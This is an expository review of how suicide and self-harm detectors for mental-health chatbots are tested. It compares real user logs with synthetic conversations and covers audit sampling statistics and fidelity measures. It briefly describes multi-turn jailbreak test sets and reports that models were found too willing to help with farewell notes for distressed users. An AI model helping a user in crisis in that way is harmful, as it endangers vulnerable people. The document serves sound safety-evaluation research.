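Another argument for real conversations is that the usual tests reveal little about ordinary use. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's chatbot, without its classifier, and several general-purpose models on four published test sets, repeating each prompt 100 times. Two of the sets were too easy. SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly unsafe requests, and every model replied safely at least 99.95% of the time. The other easy set uses multi-turn "jailbreaks", in which the user tries to get around a refusal by claiming, for instance, an academic interest. The lowest score on it was 98.9%. When nearly every model gets full marks, a developer can't use the test to choose between them or to predict how they would handle a user who writes in colours.

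On the two harder sets, Ash's reported failure rates for suicide and self-harm ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%, far above the 0.015% the team found in real use. The team takes this as a sign that test sets can misjudge real-world performance. That may be true, but these numbers are poor evidence for it, because the 0.015% is three failures among all 20,000 conversations, the great majority of which involved no risk.

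The 11.27% is how often Ash directly answered 30 questions about suicide, some of which it ought to answer, so it isn't really a failure rate either. Nearly 80% of its direct answers were to three questions, two that asked for advice about suicidal thoughts and one from someone worried about a friend.

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* provides better evidence that public tests have gaps. Its authors, all at Apple, used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks by topic, purpose and context. Suicidal ideation came up in 0.39% of the queries. Two physicians checked the labels on 80 queries and judged 97% of those labels reasonable.

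That share is well above OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT messages. But of those 73 queries, nine involve simulated users, two come from collections of search-style questions, and the rest are forum posts, so none of them shows how a real person in crisis writes to a chatbot.

GPT-5.2 counted only explicit mentions, so it may have missed some indirect ones in the benchmarks. The Apple researchers also measured only what the benchmarks contain. They say a shortage of test cases doesn't prove that models do badly on such cases, only that the benchmarks provide no evidence either way.

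### Who is missing from real logs

Supporters of synthetic data reply that real conversations are a skewed sample too. Everyone in the Ash audit had opted in, which people are probably less likely to do if they are ashamed of what they wrote or afraid of who might read it. Those people may also write the most indirectly.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 users of an app are at risk, of whom 700 say so openly and 300 only hint at it. If 60% of the open users agree to share their chats but only 20% of the guarded ones do, researchers receive chats from 420 open users and 60 guarded ones. A detector that catches 95% of open users and 40% of guarded ones will catch 423 of those 480 people, or 88%. Among all 1,000 it would catch 785, or about 79%. The test therefore overstates the detector's sensitivity by almost ten percentage points, even though every conversation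 in it is real. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate this effect for Ash.

The product also matters. People open a mental health app to talk about how they feel, and the audit found risk in between 1% and 2.7% of conversations. Insel cites an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal intent. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of users, but the two groups of users clearly differ.

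People probably reveal distress differently to a general-purpose chatbot than to a mental health app. Axios reports that Transluce found most models too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related creative writing, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. General-purpose chatbots get many writing requests, while mental health apps probably get few. A detector trained on logs from Ash, a mental health app, might therefore see hardly any examples of users in crisis asking for help with writing. Moving it to ChatGPT would be a distribution shift even though all its training data came from real users.

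Existing detectors skew the logs further. In the Ash audit, the psychologists read only a random sample and what the judge had flagged. If Slingshot trained its next classifier on the confirmed cases, that classifier could learn from the 80 misses but not from anything that both systems had missed. Reading conversations at random avoids this problem, but at six cases per 600, collecting a useful number takes a lot of reading. Users may also adapt by avoiding a word once they notice that it always brings up a crisis banner.

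Real text also doesn't come with correct labels. Tan and colleagues had three peer supporters and three clinicians label the same 30 prompts for the writer's intent, the purpose of the message and the best response. Within each group, two people's labels overlapped by about half on average. Much of that disagreement may be about how to respond rather than whether the person is at risk. The psychologists in the Ash audit, who chose from just three outcomes, agreed on 97% of conversations.

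These gaps weaken the claim that only real conversations will do, because a company can have thousands of them and still have none from users who opted out, users of other products or users no detector has noticed. But the gaps don't make invented users a better guide to real ones. An incomplete log can still contain someone who reports suicidal thoughts in shapes and colours, and a developer who reads it learns that such people exist. The audit also covered only suicide and self-harm. For delusions, researchers have had to rely on chat logs from the people affected, which are even scarcer.

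## The case for generating first and then checking against real conversations

A developer needs far fewer real conversations to check a detector than to build one. MindGuard's training set contained about 1,240 self-harm messages, but a few dozen real cases would give a rough idea of how often the detector misses such messages. The middle position is therefore to have language models write the training conversations and save the scarce real ones for testing.

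The main argument for generating first is that a developer learns more when a detector fails on a synthetic case than when it passes. Suppose a simulated user writes "cancelled my phone, paid everyone back, feels so calm now" and the detector treats it as good news. A clinician can read that message and judge whether a person at risk might write it. If so, the developer has found a weakness, even though a model wrote the message. If the detector instead flags all 500 crises in a synthetic test, the developer knows it can handle those 500 but has learned very little about how it would handle people who express themselves in ways the test left out.

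A detector's pass rate on a synthetic test depends on how many of the crises are explicit and how many are only hinted at. The developer chooses that mix, so someone has to find out how often real users only hint before the score can be used to estimate the share of real crises the detector would catch.

The asymmetry has limits. A failure on a message nobody would type is uninformative, and even a failure on a realistic message doesn't show how many users it affects. A pass is still somewhat useful because it rules out a detector that can't recognize plain statements.

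In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found that hard test cases can be a poor guide to live rates of misbehavior, even when real users wrote them. They compared two ways of forecasting how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. One used "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took an ordinary sample of past conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. In 13 comparisons where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 7 times, about as often as chance, while the ordinary sample did so 12 times.

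There were only thirteen comparisons, and they involved disallowed content such as sexual material, not detectors for users in crisis. But both sets of conversations came from real users, so the difference probably lies in how OpenAI picked them. Developers also pick the cases in a synthetic test, and writing those cases more realistically wouldn't correct for how they were picked.

### What synthetic conversations are good for

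On this view, developers can safely train on synthetic conversations because a later test on real ones will show whether the training worked. They can also use synthetic conversations for regression tests, rerunning the same cases after every change to see whether anything got worse.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, describe a guardrail that checks a chatbot's replies against four rules. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the rules, one of which requires any reply to a person in crisis to include a recognized crisis resource. A language model extracts facts from each exchange, and a program applies the rules to them. After the team revised the rules and reworded the instructions for extracting facts, the share of replies blocked rose from 6% to 16% on the same 500 borderline health prompts and replies.

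The 16% is not a forecast for real users, because the prompts came from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. But the prompts and replies stayed the same, so the revision must have caused the increase. The team traced only a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks to the new rules and the rest to the reworded instructions. Comparing two weeks of live traffic couldn't have isolated the cause as clearly, because the users would also have changed.

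Synthetic cases also let developers cover rare situations on purpose. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, published 300 scenarios that it uses to calibrate the guardrails of its chatbot, Sonder. The scenarios focus on cases where it is hard to tell whether the chatbot should carry on, show crisis resources or block the conversation. Licensed clinicians reviewed every scenario. The company describes the set as a starting point and "not a standalone certificate of safety".

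Given that warning, a developer who takes the middle position can report that a detector caught 97% of the crises in synthetic scenarios, or that version two caught more of them than version one, but not that the detector misses 3% of real users in crisis.

### Starting from real accounts

Developers can make synthetic conversations more realistic by basing them on something a person actually wrote. Areias and colleagues did this to test Sword Health's complete safety system, starting with 583 mental-health narratives from a collection of Reddit posts. GPT-5-chat turned these into backstories for three kinds of user: people at risk of harming themselves, people who intend to harm someone else, and people in no danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracted details such as gender, relationship status and severity of symptoms. Where a post didn't mention a detail, the program drew one at random to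 match US population figures. Roughly half of the main attributes came from the posts, and the rest were drawn at random.

The result was 200 patient profiles. A model played each patient in conversations with GPT-5-chat or Qwen3.5-27B, with and without the safety system, and told the patient's story openly, indirectly or bit by bit. Five licensed psychologists labelled the 662 conversations without knowing which had used the safety system. The system caught 92% of the unsafe conversations and left 85% of the safe ones unflagged.

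The simulation also allowed an experiment that would be unethical to run on people in crisis. Each pair of conversations shared the same history until the safety system first confirmed a risk. After that, only one of the two simulated patients got the system's help. With that help, the estimated probability of a proper response rose from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat.

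It is less clear how closely these conversations reflect the people who wrote the original posts. The patient model's instructions included risk factors and warning signs from published research, so the model may have replaced a poster's own way of showing distress with a textbook one. For harm to others, GPT-5-chat rewrote the narratives from the point of view of the person making the threat. The team also kept only conversations that the simulated patient ended within 50 turns, which excludes the very long chats that some vulnerable users have. Three-quarters of the conversations were unsafe, which does not match the mix in ordinary chatbot use.

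Areias and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't follow risk across repeated conversations, a limit that matters for dependence and delusions. Using real posts as seeds creates a privacy problem too, because a model may copy identifying details from them.

### Comparing simulated patients with real users

Another approach is to generate the conversations and then measure whether they resemble real ones. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) did this for *K-Bench*, a benchmark that scores chatbots on conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Their patients were also based on real accounts. People who had lived through these problems described their experiences in an earlier study, and the team expanded that material into 14,400 invented case descriptions with up to 122 variables each. The benchmark uses 200 cases.

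The team compared simulated patients with real users from 50 voice conversations with Amanda, a chatbot for depression and anxiety. It split what the users said into 1,658 pieces of about 20 words each and converted each piece into an embedding. It did the same with the lines of simulated patients played by four models, then calculated the distances between the real and synthetic embeddings.

One of the three measures was the average distance from a piece to its nearest neighbour in the other set. The four models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on it, where 0 would mean a perfect match. Their scores were also close together on the other two measures. Vowels and colleagues concluded that the simulated patients were realistic and chose GPT-4o because it did about as well as the others and cost less.

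The comparison supports a much narrower conclusion, because none of the 50 real conversations involved a person at risk. The original studies had excluded such users, so the team could compare only simulated patients who were not at risk. Only ten of the 50 conversations it generated with each model for this check involved such patients. The comparison did not test whether GPT-4o sounds like a suicidal person or someone whose partner is violent.

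The distances also have no natural threshold for passing. A useful comparison would be the distance between one half of the real conversations and the other. Pieces of 20 words can show whether simulated patients use realistic phrases, but are too short to show whether they take a realistic amount of time to admit something. Vowels and colleagues say that spontaneous disclosure, culture and use over longer periods need more study, and that all their conversations were in English and limited to 20 turns.

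They also tested GPT-4o as a judge of the finished conversations. It matched the clinicians' consensus on 94% of rated items, but on only 78% of ratings of suicide risk severity. Pairs of clinicians agreed on those severity ratings 66% of the time. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4o, because a consensus smooths out the individual errors that lower agreement between two people. A company that uses a model to label its conversations should still expect many errors on the severity of suicide risk, which is the hardest question.

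### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

A judge that makes errors can still be useful if the company measures them. A method called prediction-powered inference combines machine labels on a large sample with human labels on a small one. Let *f* be the machine's label for a conversation and *y* the clinician's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In its simplest form, the estimate is

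estimated rate = mean of *f* on the large sample + mean of (*y* − *f*) on the small sample

Suppose an LLM judge labels 1.5% of 100,000 conversations harmful. Clinicians read a separate random sample of 2,000 and find 28 harmful ones. In that sample, the judge flags 26 of those 28 plus 8 false alarms, for a total of 34. The clinicians' rate minus the judge's is (28 − 34) / 2,000, or −0.3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 1.5% − 0.3% = 1.2%.

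The clinicians' labels alone would have given 1.4%. The corrected figure is lower because the small sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged conversations than the large one. It is also more precise, with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.26. To match that precision without the judge, clinicians would have to label more than twice as many conversations.

With a worse judge, the correction can make the estimate less accurate than one based on the clinicians' labels alone. When harm is rare, the simple formula helps only if the judge makes fewer errors than there are true cases. In the example, the judge made 10 errors and there were 28 true cases. If it had raised 40 false alarms, the company would have done better to ignore it. This could easily happen in practice. The judge in the Ash audit flagged 800 conversations, while the random sample implied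 only about 200 true cases. A refined version of the method multiplies the judge's labels by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data, so that a poor judge has less influence on the estimate.

The small sample also has to come from the same conversations as the large one. A company can't use its judge's errors on synthetic chats to correct a rate measured on real ones, because the errors may be different on real text. So at this stage, a few hundred extra labels on real chats can be more useful than thousands on synthetic ones.

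### Choosing which conversations to read

Clinicians who read randomly chosen conversations spend most of their time on harmless ones. An auditor can instead sample suspicious-looking conversations more heavily, then weight each one by the number of conversations it represents. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a random sample of 1 million.

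In the invented audit below, a company has 100,000 conversations and clinicians have time to read 3,000. The middle row holds conversations that scored just under the detector's threshold.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Just under threshold | 8,000 | 1,500 | 30 | 5.33 | 160 |
| All others | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

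The detector caught an estimated 1,000 of 1,160 cases, or 86%. Without the weights, the auditor would conclude that about 9% of conversations were harmful (280 of 3,000), when the weighted estimate is 1.2%.

The weak point is the bottom row, where finding no cases in 1,000 conversations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, the other 90,000 could contain as many as 270 undetected cases, and sensitivity could be as low as 70%. If clinicians read 10,000 of these conversations and still found nothing, the limit would fall to about 27 cases and sensitivity would be at least 84%, ignoring the uncertainty in the other two rows. Careful sampling saves a lot of reading, but someone still has to read many chats that no system flagged, because the worst failures of a detector trained on synthetic text would be among them.

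### How many real cases are enough

If a detector's true sensitivity is *s*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent cases is *sⁿ*. An auditor who sees no misses can solve *sⁿ* = 0.05 for *s* to find the lowest plausible sensitivity, a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

At a prevalence of 1%, 600 random conversations contain about 6 cases. A detector that catches all 6 could still have a sensitivity as low as 61%. If it catches 30 out of 30, the lowest plausible sensitivity rises to about 90%, but finding 30 cases takes around 3,000 conversations. One miss among the 30 lowers that figure to 85%. To support a claim of 95% sensitivity, the detector would have to catch all 59 of 59 cases, which would take about 5,900 conversations to find.

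A company with real users can have clinicians read 3,000 conversations. If each conversation takes five minutes, that is 250 hours of work, or 750 if three clinicians read each one. Rarer harms require much larger samples. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample would need about 300,000 messages to contain 30 such cases. At that rate, auditors have little choice but to over-sample suspicious conversations and accept more doubt about the rest.

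These calculations assume that the clinicians' labels are right and that the cases are independent, but multiple messages from the same user aren't. A developer would naturally train the detector on the cases it missed, and would then need a fresh sample for the next test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI already tests its chatbots both offline and on live users, and the results don't always match. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the offline tests as close to a "worst case", typically using very long conversations that already contain bad behaviour by earlier models. The live measurements come from trials in which some users get the new model and others get the old one. These measurements reflect ordinary use but have wide error bars, because bad responses are rare and the trials are small.

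On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests but better with live users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the latest version of its predecessor offline and slightly better live, but OpenAI had low confidence in that live result. Someone who had seen only the offline scores would have expected both models to do worse than their predecessors on these measures.

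By May 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), these users are realistic but adversarial, and the conversation changes with the chatbot's replies. GPT-5.5 Instant scored somewhat lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on emotional reliance, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Trials with live users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the differences between the simulated and live results.

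Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described harder tests on self-harm and violence, in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. It also repeated an earlier warning that error rates on challenging cases taken from production don't represent average traffic.

Anthropic's published evaluations of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm also include synthetic tests of its response to a single message. It runs these tests without the claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives on that site, to see how the model behaves by itself. With Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that some responses on these topics had got worse, and it largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt. Catching a problem and prompting a fix is a good use of a regression test, but only real conversations can show how well the fix works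 for people in distress.

All of these tests grade the chatbot's replies, so they don't give a miss rate for a harm detector. A detector would be easier to test on real conversations, because it can read stored chats without anyone regenerating a reply. A company could run a new detector over last month's chats and have clinicians check a weighted sample before it alerts anyone.

Even so, the stored chats would leave some people out, as the Ash audit did. The study by Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but it included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models and excluded Temporary Chats, a private mode. Researchers outside OpenAI have more limited data. When the team repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for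 recent private data.

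## How closely synthetic conversations match real ones

Developers can trust synthetic conversations partly to the extent that they resemble real ones, a quality researchers call fidelity. Findings on fidelity vary with the measure used. For example, real and synthetic therapy sessions can match almost perfectly in how often the speakers alternate, even when the real turns are three times as long.

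The findings also depend on which real conversations the synthetic ones are compared with. Most studies use counselling sessions or crisis-line chats, in which a person talks to another person. People may write quite differently to a chatbot, so a synthetic chat that doesn't resemble a counselling transcript may still resemble a real chatbot conversation.

### Counting and matching words

The simplest measures are averages, such as words per message or the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. A large gap between synthetic and real conversations on one of these is a useful warning, but a match is much weaker evidence of realism, because a developer can often get one by telling the model to write shorter messages, for example.

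ROUGE, a measure from research on automatic summaries, counts the words or runs of words that two texts share. Suppose a suicidal person writes "took the dog to my moms she can keep him". The simplest version of ROUGE checks how many of those ten words appear in a synthetic message. "Took the dog to my moms for the weekend" contains six and scores 60%, although nobody is in danger. "Ive been thinking about ending my life" contains one and scores 10%.

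BERTScore allows for paraphrase. It uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding that reflects its context, then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text, so "My mothers house" would count as close to "my moms". But both measures suit tasks with a right answer, such as translation. An invented person's message has no real message it should match, and a very high score may only mean that the model that wrote it copied someone's words.

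### Comparing whole collections

Other measures compare the two collections without pairing up texts. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a similarity score *k* for any two texts, which is high when their embeddings are close:

MMD² = mean *k*(real, real) + mean *k*(synthetic, synthetic) − 2 × mean *k*(real, synthetic)

If synthetic texts are as similar to real ones as the texts within each set are to one another, the terms cancel and MMD is near zero. MMD has no natural threshold for deciding that synthetic texts are close enough to real ones, and neither do the embedding distances that Vowels and colleagues calculated for K-Bench.

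MAUVE sorts the embeddings into clusters, then compares how the real and synthetic texts are spread across them. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, adapted this method to chatbot users. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background, reacted to answers and so on. The researchers embedded the descriptions and sorted them into 500 clusters. If *P*(*c*) is the share of real users in cluster *c* and *Q*(*c*) is the share of simulated ones, one of their measures is

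KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) log [*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*)]

This number, the forward KL divergence, grows when simulated users rarely do things real users often do. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives a number that grows when simulated users do things real users rarely do. A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, combines both kinds of error and is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

Mehri and colleagues found the large gaps between simulated and real users only when they embedded descriptions of behaviour. When they embedded the conversations themselves, every simulator looked close to real users. Embeddings of raw text depend strongly on topic, and the simulated users had been given the real users' goals. This is a reason to doubt the reassuring result for K-Bench, which also came from embeddings of raw text, in 20-word pieces.

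Researchers can also train a classifier to tell real text from synthetic. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. A classifier can detect differences that nobody thought to measure, but its score doesn't show whether they matter. For example, the score could be equally high because the synthetic text uses curly apostrophes or because it contains no veiled threats.

### How rare cases can go missing

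All these measures can miss a serious difference if it affects only a few conversations. In this invented example, messages average 13 words in both collections, and the ordinary chats are impossible to tell apart.

| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary chats | 980 | 980 |
| Crises stated outright | 6 | 18 |
| Crises only hinted at | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The synthetic and real conversations have the same average length and the same share of crises. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them across the three groups is about 0.004. Mehri and colleagues measured 0.020 and 0.028 between two sets of real users, so 0.004 would look like ordinary variation. Even the best possible classifier would reach an AUROC of only 0.51 in telling the synthetic conversations from the real ones.

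Users only hint at the crisis in 70% of the real crisis conversations, compared with 10% of the synthetic ones. Among the 20 crisis conversations alone, the divergence is about 0.2, fifty times as large as in the full set. A developer can see this problem only by comparing the crisis conversations separately, which requires real ones.

### Asking people whether it looks real

Human raters can notice that a message sounds wrong even when its statistics match those of real messages. In a 2026 validation of VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, licensed clinicians generally found the simulated users realistic.

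It is hard to know what clinicians compare the simulated users with when they give such a rating. They know how patients talk in a session, but few have read many of the messages patients send to a chatbot when alone. Their approval shows that a conversation is plausible, but not that such conversations are as common in real use as they are in the test. Someone who rates conversations one at a time may also fail to notice that all the simulated users admit to suicidal thoughts at about the same point.

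### Length and the order of disclosure

*How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real transcripts of prolonged exposure therapy with 200 synthetic ones written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the client recounts the trauma repeatedly and in detail. Speakers alternated at a rate of 0.99 in the real sessions and 0.98 in the synthetic ones. This match is almost meaningless, because the researchers had merged consecutive turns by the same speaker, after which almost any dialogue would score close to 1.

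Real turns averaged 68.7 words and synthetic ones 22.9. Real turns also varied far more in length, with a standard deviation of about 136 words compared with about 19. A real client sometimes talks for minutes without a break, but the synthetic clients never produced a comparably long turn. The real conversations were spoken sessions of an hour or more, so they are a poor guide to how much people type.

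The paper overstates how closely the synthetic sessions match real ones on several clinical measures. It treats very small p-values for features such as emotional engagement and the handling of avoidance as evidence that the two sets match, but it used a test for differences, so small p-values are evidence that they differ. The test found no clear difference on three measures, including how distress changed over the session, but this does not establish that the sets match on them.

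Typed counselling gives a closer comparison. Qi and Inaba (2026), in *CounselTraj*, counted the exchanges between client and counsellor in seven datasets.

| Dataset | Who supplied the client's words | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---:|
| SmileChat | Language model | 5.6 |
| CPsyCounD | Language model | 7.9 |
| CACTUS | Language model | 15.0 |
| PsyDTCorpus | Language model | 18.1 |
| KokoroChat | Trained counsellors playing clients | 35.5 |
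| AnnoMI | People in filmed demonstrations | 36.1 |
| PsyDial-D4 | Language model, around a real counsellor's turns | 37.8 |

The fully synthetic sessions are at most half as long as the others. Qi and Inaba class the bottom three datasets as human-collected, but none contains the original words of a client seeking help, so the comparison is largely between models and people role-playing.

Qi and Inaba also looked at when clients say the most. In KokoroChat, clients start with short messages, say more towards the middle, and become brief again as the counsellor sums up and offers suggestions. Synthetic clients tend to write their longest messages at the start. They also give more detailed descriptions, ask for advice more often, and produce fewer of the short answers and "mm-hm" replies that are common in human conversations. A detector trained on synthetic conversations would therefore learn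 from few examples of people who take many messages to reach the point.

In PsyDial-D4, the counsellor turns come from real sessions, but a language model rewrote the client turns for privacy. These clients also say the most at the start, as fully synthetic clients do. This pattern is therefore more likely to come from how models write clients than from the counsellors' questions.

Qi and Inaba lengthened synthetic sessions by first using patterns from KokoroChat to plan what each turn should do. For dialogues from SmileChat, the average score from two model judges rose from 1.93 to 4.28 out of 5. However, the judges scored the quality of the counselling, which doesn't necessarily show how closely the sessions resemble real ones.

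### What people reveal about themselves

Synthetic users can reveal as much personal information as real users but different kinds. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues drew 240 profiles from a US health survey. Claude played each person in a chat with a GPT model that hadn't seen the profile. The researchers instructed Claude to write casually and treat personal details as private. A model then checked which of 21 personal attributes it could infer from each chat, and did the same for HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts.

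The totals were almost identical, at 9.03 attributes per synthetic chat and 9.11 per real session. Underneath, 17 of the 21 attributes differed significantly.

| Attribute | Synthetic chats | Real sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current or past mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Occupation | 45.0% | 25.9% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Educational level | 27.9% | 59.9% |
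| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |

Synthetic users mention clinical facts more often than real clients do and most biographical details less often, although they mention occupation more. Real clients often reveal their age or sex in passing, by mentioning a husband or a school run, whereas a model told to play someone in distress talks mainly about the distress.

Some of this gap may come from HOPE. Its transcripts record people talking to counsellors, and the researchers call it an imperfect reference whose sessions vary in quality. A person who opens a chatbot to talk about feeling low may go straight to the symptoms, as Claude did, and never mention a school run. The excess clinical language is still a concern because a detector could learn to rely on it.

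### How distress rises and falls

In *Empath*, distress fell during both real and synthetic crisis chats, but in different ways. The real chats were 2,478 conversations about grief between volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American service, and texters who identified as Black. A small language model labelled each message with one of 37 emotions, and the researchers grouped the labels into negative, neutral and positive.

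After a negative message, the real texter's next message was also negative 84.1% of the time, compared with 89.4% for synthetic texters. If those chances stayed constant, a run of negative messages would last about 6 messages on average for real texters (1 / 0.159) and about 9 for synthetic ones (1 / 0.106). Real texters moved directly from a negative message to a positive one 14.9% of the time, often well before the conversation ended, compared with 10.3% for synthetic texters.

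The researchers also sorted the conversations into five patterns of distress, such as early relief, late relief and distress that never lifts. Each pattern accounted for about a fifth of the real chats. When one model wrote the whole chat, distress started high and fell steadily in 34% of chats, compared with 19% of real ones. When two models took turns, 64% of chats ended with the distress unresolved, partly because of how the program ended conversations.

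These real chats are typed and involve people in crisis, so they are closer than most to the text a harm detector would process. But texters reported their race in an optional survey afterwards, so the data leave out anyone who skipped it, and those people may have been in a worse state when they left the chat. The labelling model also mislabelled some messages in African American Language. It marked one texter as hopeful for writing that only their son understood their pain, when the message was about how alone they felt. Such errors can make real and synthetic text seem more or less alike than they are.

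Several of the same researchers then compared a wider range of datasets in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They used ESConv, a set of 1,300 typed peer-support chats, as their reference for real conversations. The table shows how often a client's mood changed from one message to the next and how many conversations ended positively.

| Dataset | How people or models made it | Mood changes | Positive endings |
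|---|---|---:|---:|
| ESConv | Peer supporters and help-seekers | 39% | 67% |
| AnnoMI | People in filmed demonstrations | 41% | 28% |
| SimPsyDial | Two models, based on real posts | 33% | 84% |
| PsyChain | Several models working together | 22% | 88% |
| PsychEval | One model, based on clinical cases | 51% | 48% |
| Dual Agent | Two models, for this study | 12% | 20% |
| Zero-shot | Models writing whole chats, for this study | 24% | 61% |

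With some methods of generating synthetic conversations, nearly every simulated client recovers, while with others most are unchanged at the end. The results closely follow the instructions in the prompts. For example, PsychEval's prompts specify resistance and uneven emotions, and its simulated clients change mood more often than real clients do.

Humans supplied every word of AnnoMI, yet only one synthetic dataset in the table, Dual Agent, has an ending rate further from ESConv's. A difference from ESConv can therefore come from the type of conversation, not only from machine authorship.

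The mix of emotions is more informative for detection. In ESConv, the most common label for a client's message was neutral, at 17%, followed by gratitude and hope. In the combined synthetic sets, self-doubt, fear and anxiety were the most common. Synthetic clients seem to express distress more persistently than real people who are struggling, who spend many of their messages on other things.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues found that emotion varied much less from turn to turn in their synthetic chats than in the real conversations in HOPE, but part of the gap may come from how they measured it. They scored each turn by averaging the emotional weight of its words. The real turns were shorter, and scores vary more when there are fewer words to average.

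Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, avoided this problem by scoring every stretch of ten words. They compared 58 real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, transcribed from public videos, with ten matched samples from CACTUS. Emotional intensity varied far more in the real dialogues when both speakers were combined. Among clients, whose words matter most for detection, the difference was significant in only six of the ten samples for intensity and one for pleasantness. Clients who let their sessions be posted online may be unusually comfortable or careful.

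The same study checked whether emotions rose and fell at similar points in different sessions. For the pleasantness of clients' words, the average correlation was 0.014 between a real and a synthetic session and 0.015 between two real sessions. Real clients therefore shared no common pattern for synthetic clients to match, although the researchers took the 0.014 as a failure to imitate real clients. The clearer difference is that synthetic clients resembled one another more than real clients did, with a correlation of 0.215 between two synthetic sessions.

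### Whether clients react to what they are told

In a real conversation, what one person says affects what the other says next. Gong and colleagues measured, in bits, how much the counsellor's behaviour reveals about the client's next emotional state when the client's current state is already known. Suppose half of a counsellor's turns are suggestions and half are questions, and clients in high distress calm down 70% of the time after a suggestion and 30% after a question. Knowing which one the counsellor chose then provides about 0.12 bits of information about whether the client will calm down. If clients calm down equally often after both, it provides none.

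The researchers compared turns from the same stage of a conversation so that speakers wouldn't appear to be responding to each other just because both were following a script towards a happy ending. ESConv, which contains conversations between real people, scored only 0.039 bits for the counsellor's strategy and 0.019 bits for the counsellor's emotion. All the synthetic datasets scored significantly lower on emotion, and most scored lower on strategy.

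Synthetic counsellors also responded in a narrower range of ways. Suggestions and questions made up 94% of the counsellor's turns in PsychEval, compared with 38% in ESConv. ESConv's supporters talked about their own lives in 12% of turns, which synthetic counsellors almost never did. This lack of personal disclosure may not matter for a harm detector, because a chatbot has no personal life to talk about. A synthetic counsellor may therefore be a better stand-in for a chatbot than a human volunteer is.

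The client's side is more worrying. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated clients often drop their resistance after a few turns and accept whatever the counsellor proposes. Even in the team's own simulator, which has explicit rules for when a client should resist, clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns when general-purpose models played the counsellor. The researchers didn't measure how often real clients give in, so the size of the error is unknown. If real users argue, sulk or change the subject for longer, synthetic chats contain too little of the behaviour that often surrounds a disclosure.

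### Simulated users outside therapy

Researchers can give people and simulators the same task in studies of customer service, coding and search, but not in crisis research. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They then had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent.

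An index from 0 to 100 combined the user's style, how they gave information, how they asked for clarification, how they reacted to problems, how often the agent succeeded and how the user rated it. The researchers had collected three separate groups of human results, so they could also calculate how closely people match other people. People scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Many of the therapy comparisons lack this human baseline.

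The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with them, compared with 63.6% with human customers. They also tended to give all the details at once and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the humans', and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. But the humans were also acting, and a paid participant who pretends to need a flight changed has less reason to lose patience than someone stuck at an airport.

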